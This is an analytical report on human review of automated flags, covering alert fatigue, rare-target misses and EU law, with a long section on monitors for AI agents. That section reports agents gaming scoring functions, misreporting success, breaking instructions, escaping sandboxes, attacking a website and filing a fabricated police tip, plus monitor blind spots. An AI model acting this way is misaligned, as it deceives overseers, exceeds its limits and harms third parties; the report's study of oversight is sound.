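Rare bad cases are a more serious problem. With ten frauds per 100,000 claims, a reviewer who dismisses all 5,008 flags without reading them responds appropriately 99.8% of the time. The measure could even improve if reviewers stopped reading flags altogether. Operators in such fields should therefore count responses to true flags separately, since thousands of correct dismissals would otherwise hide a fall in those responses.

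### Crying wolf

People can also ignore alarms without being tired, because they have learned that the alarms are usually false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Hussain and colleagues mention a 1997 plane crash in which control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it went off so often for no reason.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them, in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. Most of the others responded to all of the alarms or to none.

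Matching is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). At low precision, matching can make a detector almost useless. Reviewers who investigated a random 0.16% of the 5,008 flags would open eight files and have just over a 1% chance of finding any of the eight frauds.

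Reviewers seldom choose at random, since they can usually see some of the case before deciding how much effort to give it. The experiment is most relevant to the initial decision about whether to open an alert. It also suggests that distrust can develop within a single session, whereas fatigue is supposed to take longer to build up. Distrust may be easier to reverse than fatigue, because people who match their responses to the alarms' reliability should respond more often once the alarms improve.

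### Missing what rarely appears

Reviewers who open every flagged file may still miss bad cases because they see them so rarely. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for targets in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people miss more targets when targets are rare mostly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changes. Demanding more evidence is partly reasonable, because an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a gun when guns are rare. But it is a bad choice when missing a gun is much worse than searching unnecessarily.

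Some misses may be slips by people answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
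|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without corrections, the result closely matched that of Wolfe and colleagues. With corrections, the difference between rare and common tools was no longer statistically significant, though with only ten people in the group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that the effect explained radiologists' errors, and they cite a large study of radiologists that did not find it.

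*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. The effect may be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Wandering attention may be part of the reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) drew that conclusion from an experiment with 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

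Feedback on each case also affects how people judge later ones. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments, including one on road hazards and one on diseased blood cells, in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they received feedback. Repeatedly being told that there was nothing to find probably taught them to expect nothing. In some tasks without feedback, people began to count milder examples as targets when clear ones became scarce. A fraud team that never learns how its cases turned out could therefore become stricter as fraud declines, while a team that repeatedly learns that its alarms were false could become too lenient.

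A flag should reduce the rare-target effect, because bad cases are more common among flagged cases than among all cases. In the invented system, 14% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all claims, which is close to the middle row of the table above. But when only ten claims in 100,000 are fraudulent, the share among flagged claims is 0.16%, well below the 1% at which Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed almost a third of targets. These experiments mostly involved quick searches of pictures without flags, so the miss rates may not apply to someone reading a benefit claim.

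The share of bad cases caught is the product of the success rates at each stage. If a detector flags 80% of bad cases, reviewers open half of the flags, and they recognise 70% of the bad cases they open, the whole process catches 28% of bad cases (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70). An operator who reports only the detector's 80% sensitivity would overstate how many bad cases the process catches.

### What a dismissed flag can still change

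Even if doctors dismiss four out of five alerts, the alerts may still influence them, because the override rate measures how often people disagree with alerts, not how often alerts change their decisions. Operators could nonetheless cite a high override rate in their defence, arguing that staff who overrule the software so often are plainly not obeying it.

Trials with a control group can measure how much alerts change decisions. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients and found that alerts roughly doubled the odds that doctors would prescribe as intended (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 1.01 to 4.27). If 11% of doctors would have changed a risky prescription without an alert, doubling the odds would raise that to about 20%, and doctors would still override about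 80% of alerts. Alerts can therefore influence decisions even when doctors override most of them.

This influence did not clearly help patients. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, but the 95% interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. The alerts may have prevented too few serious interactions to show up in eight studies, or doctors may have changed prescriptions other than the dangerous ones.

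Reviewers also spend time on flags that they correctly dismiss. At ten minutes each, the 5,008 flags in the bottom row of the first table would take about 835 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. That leaves less time for other cases, much as ShotSpotter's alerts took Chicago's officers away from other calls. If claims are paid only after review, the 5,000 honest claimants flagged along with eight fraudulent ones also have to wait for their money.

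A dismissed flag usually stays on file. Suppose a reviewer dismisses a flag with a 0.16% chance of being right, and it turns out to be the one true flag in 626. An investigator who opens that file will see the dismissed warning, but not the 625 false warnings in other files that made dismissing it reasonable. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) lists legal consequences for doctors and their employers among the implications of alert fatigue.

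Fear of such consequences can push reviewers towards paperwork as well as towards a sanction. When prescribing software asks why a doctor is overriding an alert, one of the most common answers is that they "will monitor" the patient. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where doctors gave that answer. Some doctors may have forgotten, or monitored the patient without recording it, but many probably chose the answer because it closed the window and looked responsible.

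A low-precision flag can therefore burden reviewers in ways the override rate doesn't measure, even when it has little effect on what most of them conclude. It takes up their time whether or not they believe it, and it exposes them to blame when they don't.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers usually judge a remedy by whether people accept more alerts, but that is an improvement only if the additional alerts are correct. Just five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients.

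The most obvious remedy is to send fewer alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen without the pharmacists paying more attention. If they had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital had removed 50 of those 93, they would have overridden 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. Removing useless alerts is still worthwhile because it saves time. Ancker and colleagues suggest starting with repeated alerts for the same patient, which is promising, but their study did not test it.

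Removing alerts is hard because someone has to take responsibility for the ones that would have been right. Hussain and colleagues report that hospitals struggle to justify switching alerts off, partly because of pressure from patient safety groups. Raising the threshold has the same drawback.

Tailoring alerts to people's roles has somewhat better support. Hussain and colleagues compared 22 studies that had checked patients' records. Doctors accepted advice 39% of the time when it interrupted them in a pop-up, and 62% of the time when it reached them another way. In four of the seven studies without pop-ups, the alert went to a pharmacist, who decided whether to raise it with the doctor. The studies covered different hospitals and kinds of alert, so something other than the pharmacist may explain part of the gap.

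The pharmacists may have succeeded because they filtered out false alarms. Suppose that a first reader of the invented system's 5,750 flags passes on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. A second reviewer then receives 720 true flags and 495 false ones, a precision of 59% instead of 14%. But the first reader still has to review all 5,750, and misses 80 more frauds. Tailoring by role gives the work of sorting out false alarms to someone better placed to do it, which is worthwhile only if that person has the time and does not become fatigued in turn.

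The evidence for tiering, which means making alerts about greater dangers more prominent, is mixed. Paterno and colleagues reported in 2009 that doctors complied more often with tiered alerts, but Hussain and colleagues saw no advantage across the studies they compared. They also saw no benefit from requiring a reason for each override or from adding buttons for common corrections. Clinicians seem to like the principle behind tiering. One clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* was willing to accept false positives for more serious risks.

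Most remedies tried for the rare-target effect have not worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing people up and making them answer more slowly. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding images known to contain cancer did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Planted cases can still be useful for measuring how much reviewers miss.

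## Monitors that flag the actions of AI agents for people to check

An AI agent that works for hours leaves a transcript, a log of its actions and their results that often includes its written reasoning. Some transcripts run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million. Developers therefore use a second model, the monitor, to read transcripts and pass the most suspicious ones to people. Research on AI control builds on the same general idea, that a more trusted model scores a more capable model's work and people check what it flags.

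Some monitors read finished transcripts, while others check each action before the agent carries it out. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes both kinds at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment while the test is running. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors search the transcripts of past tests. Only the transcript monitors are strictly flag-only, but they can't find harm until after the agent has done it.

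*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor in which an auditing model labels an agent's actions as benign, suspicious or malicious. The monitor flags the whole run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. Because auditing is expensive, the researchers also tried a gate, a set of rules for when to call the auditing model.

| | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
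|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor without a gate | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Auditor with an untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Auditor with a tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The untuned gate saved less than a third of the tokens but more than halved the share of unsafe runs that the system caught, presumably because the auditor never saw many of the harmful actions. This selection effect occurs between two pieces of software, before a person is involved. The researchers then used a language model to tune both the gate and the auditor's instructions. The tuned system caught almost as many unsafe runs as the ungated auditor and flagged half as many safe ones.

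### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that the company built after an internal model misbehaved. The model could work on its own for very long periods and did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it published them on the public site GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already used the results in their own work, so a monitor that flagged the post an hour later would have been too late to prevent this.

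OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads each session as a whole, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome the user would reject. When the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user investigates and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

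The pause takes effect before any human review, as DWP's suspensions of benefit payments once did. But a DWP employee gains nothing personally by approving an advance, whereas OpenAI's reviewer is the user waiting for the model to finish. Users might therefore dismiss alarms too readily, though OpenAI has not published data on how they responded.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access.

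OpenAI's account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the monitor, including what share of sessions it covers, how quickly it reacts, how many sessions it has paused and how many of those pauses were false alarms. The company made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a nuisance. OpenAI also says that it has observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access, which is reassuring only if the monitor or the users can detect it.

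### How much misbehaviour AI auditors catch

Measuring how much a monitor misses requires transcripts that people have already checked. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published such a collection and used it to test monitors. Each monitor's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best monitors scored 0.96 for reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task, and 0.91 for sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

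In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. With the false positive rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor flagged a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 model had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass. The sandbagging results are less informative about real agents because researchers typically produced those cases by instructing a model to sabotage its work.

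Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have prevented the refusals. An operator has to count a refusal as a failure, because if the system records only flags, a transcript that the monitor refused to label looks the same as a harmless one.

A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports a 98% detection rate for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The first figure agrees with Hall and Thompson's "nearly all". The second means that 40% of flags are correct, a precision that depends on how common misbehaviour is. If the false positive rate were 5%, 3,000 false alarms would imply 60,000 harmless transcripts. At 98% detection, 2,000 catches imply about 2,040 bad transcripts, so the base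 rate would be about 3.3%. A false positive rate of 3% and a base rate of 2% would give nearly the same ratio of false alarms to catches.

A base rate of 2% or 3% is plausible for some behaviours. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, the agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the set. At that base rate, an auditor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise about five false alarms for every two catches.

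More serious behaviour seems to be much rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of responses. If one transcript in 10,000 were bad, the same auditor would raise about 500 false alarms for every catch. The comparison is rough because a transcript can contain many responses and Anthropic's figure counts only what its monitoring found.

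Hall and Thompson draw a sensible distinction between two uses of these auditors. They think that the models they tested are not suited to catching almost every bad case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of that kind can correct for known errors. If f is the share of transcripts flagged, s the sensitivity and a the false positive rate, then

base rate = (f − a) / (s − a)

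If an auditor with a sensitivity of 98% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6.86% of transcripts, the formula gives a base rate of 2%. But if the false positive rate is actually 6%, the base rate is only about 0.9%. So when misbehaviour is rare, even this use requires knowing the false positive rate very precisely. A rate measured on METR's transcripts may not hold for an ordinary company's agents.

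An agent that tries honestly and fails can leave a transcript that looks like an attempt to cheat. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling failure from cheating. Better models should thus reduce false alarms, but they may also leave the reviewer with the hardest cases.

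### When the agent asks for permission

Developers also have agents ask a person for approval before acting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user by default to approve each command or file change. These prompts resemble flags from a detector with a very low threshold, because they appear for routine actions as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

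Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove fatigue, just as doctors' high override rates don't. When Claude presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39% of plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because they wanted the task done another way.

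Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

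Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like an effect of repetition, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. They may not have read or understood the commands. Many had probably also learned not to expect danger, as people do when they search for rare targets.

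The testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, where their help would have mattered most. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers rejected only 6 of them (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (15%). If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Real users may be more careful than these testers, who were working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product can work with fewer interruptions. Because every planted command was dangerous, the experiment can't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse it.

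Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. The comparison leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag, so it could mislead if those systems were better at spotting harm in one mode than in the other.

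Many users had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had created a rule allowing certain commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and in August 2026 made it the default for most individual and team subscribers. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

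Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions without waiting for a person, so it is not a flag-only system. The user becomes involved if Claude asks for permission after a block. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users should therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them should matter. People might read them more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

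### What Anthropic's monitoring found late

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude had done so. Anthropic's staff therefore learned of these incidents from the review, not from a flag at the time.

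Anthropic later searched far more widely and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. In one, Claude attacked a real company's website. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

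A detector with a false positive rate of 5% would produce about 24 million false flags on the 481 million transcripts in that search. To keep the number below 1,000, the rate would have to be about two in a million. Whatever method Anthropic used, it must have discarded nearly all the transcripts before people reviewed the rest, and nobody outside the company can tell how many real incidents it discarded.

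In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several more unintended actions, including one from a different kind of test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been generating and performing tasks on randomly selected webpages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the model filled in a police form and claimed to remember someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. The tip was marked as spam, and the Philadelphia police did not pass it on for investigation.

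Claude sent the fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on July 18, and Anthropic made it public 83 days later, on October 9. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it. Anthropic may have discovered the tip sooner, since those two months include any time between discovering it and telling the police. But even a short delay would have been too long if officers had acted on the tip.

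Anthropic's earlier review covered cybersecurity tests, so it probably could not have found the tip. A monitor that looked only for broken rules might have missed it too, because Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Someone had to realise that an invented witness statement was a problem even though no rule mentioned it.

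Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a sound response and an admission that the company does not yet know whether its monitoring is that reliable. The disclosures can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because they cover only the incidents Anthropic eventually found.

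### What a missing flag is worth

People who oversee agents rely on the absence of a flag even more than Wikipedia's volunteers or radiologists do, because they will never read most of the transcripts. How much an unflagged transcript should reassure them depends on the monitor's sensitivity.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many transcripts need checking in a related task, finding faults in the tests that developers give to agents. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence, people who notice 80% of faults would need to check about 75 transcripts and find none. An AI scanner that notices only 50% would need about 120. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with that scanner would take about 60,000 transcripts without a flag.

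This reasoning fails if the monitor cannot detect a particular kind of misbehaviour. A monitor can catch 90% of bad transcripts overall and still miss every one of a particular kind, no matter how many transcripts it processes. For example, Stein, Brown and colleagues find in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that monitors that judge each transcript separately miss harm that becomes visible only when someone compares several transcripts.

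A monitor could also miss an agent's mistakes because the two resemble each other. Unlike a fraud detector, which doesn't work the way a fraudster reasons, a language model that reads an agent's transcript may find the agent's mistaken reasoning as convincing as the agent did. Anthropic found that Claude, during the cybersecurity incidents, tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A monitor with the same tendency could read the transcript and agree that the target was only a simulation, though this is an inference, because Anthropic's finding concerns the agent and not a monitor.

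METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Hall and Thompson describe, provides more direct evidence. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They found that one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The agents were also OpenAI's, but it's unclear whether that was the cause. A long and confident transcript might sway another company's model just as easily. Hall and Thompson are starting to study whether models judge others from the same company too leniently.

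Monitors may also rely too much on what the agent writes about its own reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when that reasoning was the main clue. But in METR's earlier test, making the agents' reasoning vaguer or harder to follow had relatively little effect on the monitors. The results are compatible if the transcripts in METR's test contained enough other evidence, such as the agent's actions.

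### Explanations that may persuade

A monitor can also explain in fluent prose why it flagged an action, which most fraud scores and Wikipedia's coloured marks don't do. A good explanation saves the reviewer time and makes the flag easier to check. But it gives the reviewer one interpretation of the evidence before they have formed their own, much as Mayfield's print led the FBI's examiners to see features that weren't there.

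Training can make the explanations less trustworthy. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors to question other models and look for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying a behaviour they had planted, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or present conclusions it had not established. They largely fixed this by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with nothing to find. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't prove that the investigation was careful, though the result doesn't show that monitors already in use invent evidence.

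Evidence on whether such explanations mislead people is mostly indirect. The METR investigators wrote that their impressions were "likely colored by analysis agents' biases", but this was their own judgement, not a measurement. They could hardly have avoided the risk, because a reviewer with millions of tokens to check needs to be told where to look. DWP, by contrast, can hide its model's score and still give an employee the whole file to read.

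Mohl and colleagues' scanners found some faults that people would have been unlikely to discover by reading transcripts at random. However, the people who labelled the 742 transcripts in the final test could see the scanners' output while deciding whether each transcript contained a fault, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they are. People labelled the 770 development transcripts without the scanners, but those were different transcripts, so comparing the two sets would not show how much the output influenced the labellers.

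## When the law treats a flag as influencing a decision

The claim that a person always makes the final decision is a legal argument as well as an answer to critics. European law imposes extra duties on software that influences certain decisions about people, and on decisions that software makes alone. An operator can avoid those duties if its flags neither influence such decisions nor make them. But the legal tests differ from the causal test, which compares what happens to the same case with and without a flag. The law can therefore exempt a flag that changes outcomes.

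### The AI Act's exemption

The European Union's AI Act lists sensitive uses of AI in its Annex III, such as grading students, choosing between job applicants and deciding eligibility for public benefits. A system intended for one of these uses normally counts as high-risk. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, must make sure that it is accurate and that people can oversee it. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027.

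Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". According to Recital 53, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, and therefore none on its outcome. A provider has to show only that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

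| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | Flagging incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Scoring or ranking material for the person who will assess it |
| (b) Improves the result of finished human work | Tidying the wording of a completed promotion report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones | Comparing hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
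| (d) Prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a claim | Recommending a decision on the claim |

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself satisfy any of these conditions. The Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change the provider's intended purpose for the system, so the reviewer's role matters only as evidence of how limited the system's task is. A provider also can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into modules that each look procedural. If their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system.

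A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, economic situation or likely behaviour. Predicting how likely each person is to commit fraud fits this definition, but sorting people by age or height may not.

Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies. They must document their assessment before putting the system into service, and enter the system in a public EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, removed two items from that entry, including the summary of the provider's reasons. The public will therefore be able to see which condition a provider relies on but not why, although the authorities can ask for the full assessment.

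The same amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems will be covered only if their design changes significantly. However, systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare office could therefore run an existing fraud model for several more years before these duties apply.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have adopted a final version by late November. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Freshfields still expects the guidelines to shape what companies do and what regulators expect of them (*EU AI Act Unpacked #32*, 2026).

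### A second look at a teacher's marks

Condition (c) covers a system that detects departures from earlier patterns of decision-making, as long as the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The example in Recital 53 is software that checks a teacher's marks afterwards for departures from that teacher's usual grading. Software that flags a strange payment or benefit claim does not qualify, because it detects unusual behaviour by the customer or claimant rather than unusual decisions.

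Suppose a history teacher whose marks usually average 60 gives one class an average of 72. On the European Commission's reading, the teacher must finish marking before the software examines the marks. The software may then compare them with earlier marks, but it may not infer marking criteria from the earlier marks and propose new ones. It should "not only flag" a discrepancy but also provide information about it, such as which questions account for the difference. A person must then carry out a "meaningful and comprehensive" review of the software's result together with what the teacher considered, including the essays, so lowering every mark by 12 after a glance at the averages would not be enough.

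Comparing a mark with similar ones can come close to proposing a different mark. If software reports that an essay received 75 and that similar essays usually received 62, it has only described a discrepancy, but a reviewer could easily take 62 to be the right mark.

The duty to provide information also conflicts with hiding the flag, which is how DWP keeps its model's score from affecting employees' judgement. A school could do both by having a colleague re-mark the essays before seeing the discrepancy, though the Commission does not ask for this. A colleague who sees the discrepancy first may look for reasons to confirm it, as the FBI's examiners did after seeing Mayfield's fingerprint.

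A flag can still influence a mark when the review is done properly. Suppose a colleague re-marks every flagged essay and no others, and changes one mark in five without being swayed by the flag. In the formula that splits a flag's influence into selection and judgement, r1 is 1, r0 is 0, and s1 and s0 are both 0.20. The flag raises the chance of a changed mark from zero to 20%, entirely through selection. The software could still be exempt, because condition (c) allows a comparison to lead to a changed decision after proper review. That is defensible, since someone has reconsidered the whole essay.

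Software of this kind can also come close to profiling the person who made the decisions. The recruitment software in the table is high-risk because it evaluates the recruiters as well as comparing their decisions. Reporting that one class's marks are unusually high therefore seems to stay outside the high-risk category, but rating the teacher as lenient may not.

### Two systems in a benefits office

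Suppose a benefits office has a decision checker, which examines decisions officials have already made, and a fraud score, which is used to select new claims for investigation. Both only flag cases, and a person decides what to do about them.

The decision checker looks for decisions that differ from those in similar cases, such as a refusal of housing support to someone whose income matches that of people who received it. It makes the comparison after officials have finished their assessments, and a quality team with access to the original evidence decides whether the discrepancy matters. The European Commission considers that a system like this could qualify for the exemption under condition (c), provided that it doesn't propose outcomes for live cases or evaluate staff. The office could lose the exemption if it used the results in annual appraisals or had the software predict which claimants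 had lied.

The fraud score meets none of the four conditions. Scoring claims is more than a narrow procedural task. No official has assessed the claim yet, so there is no finished work to improve and no completed decision to compare with earlier ones. The score evaluates the individual claim, which goes beyond preparation. It also almost certainly profiles claimants, because it uses their personal data to predict dishonesty.

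The Commission gives a nearly identical example, in which software flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud and a case handler then assesses whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The Commission classifies the software as high-risk because a flag determines whether the applicant faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. This reasoning accounts for the selection effect, and it applies even if the case handler's judgement is completely independent of the flag.

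Amsterdam's description of Smart Check as a system that "only advises" would therefore not have exempted it. DWP's advances model would probably be high-risk in an EU country too, though the Act does not apply to a British department paying British benefits.

However, a system that influences decisions falls under this part of the Act only if its use is on the list. The credit scoring category excludes software that detects financial fraud, so a bank's fraud detector falls outside it even if the bank also uses the output to assess whether an applicant can repay. Because of a false flag, an honest person could be refused a loan as easily as a benefit. Flagging Wikipedia edits is not on the list either, although the flags strongly affect reverts.

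### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and it requires safeguards. In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for operators to avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to a person. Its judgment, in case C-634/21, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA.

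SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

The Court rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case reported that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

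The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the refusal of the loan counted as a decision, applicants could ask the lender to explain it, but the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but it would not have to explain the score because it would not have made a decision. The judgment therefore places the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA.

The same reasoning could apply to a flag that reviewers almost always follow. But the Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be, and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show how much reviewers rely on the flag. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90% of the same applicants without a score, because they can see the same unpaid debts, the score accounts for only 5 percentage points. If they would have refused 20%, it accounts for 75 points.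 An outsider who sees only the 95% figure can't tell which is true.

The ruling mainly concerns the judgement effect. An employee who cannot see a score can't rely on it, so hiding the score would help an operator much more under this test than under the AI Act. It is less clear whether sending a claim for review can itself be a decision with significant effects. Delaying an advance by a day probably isn't serious enough, but pausing someone's benefit until the review is finished might be.

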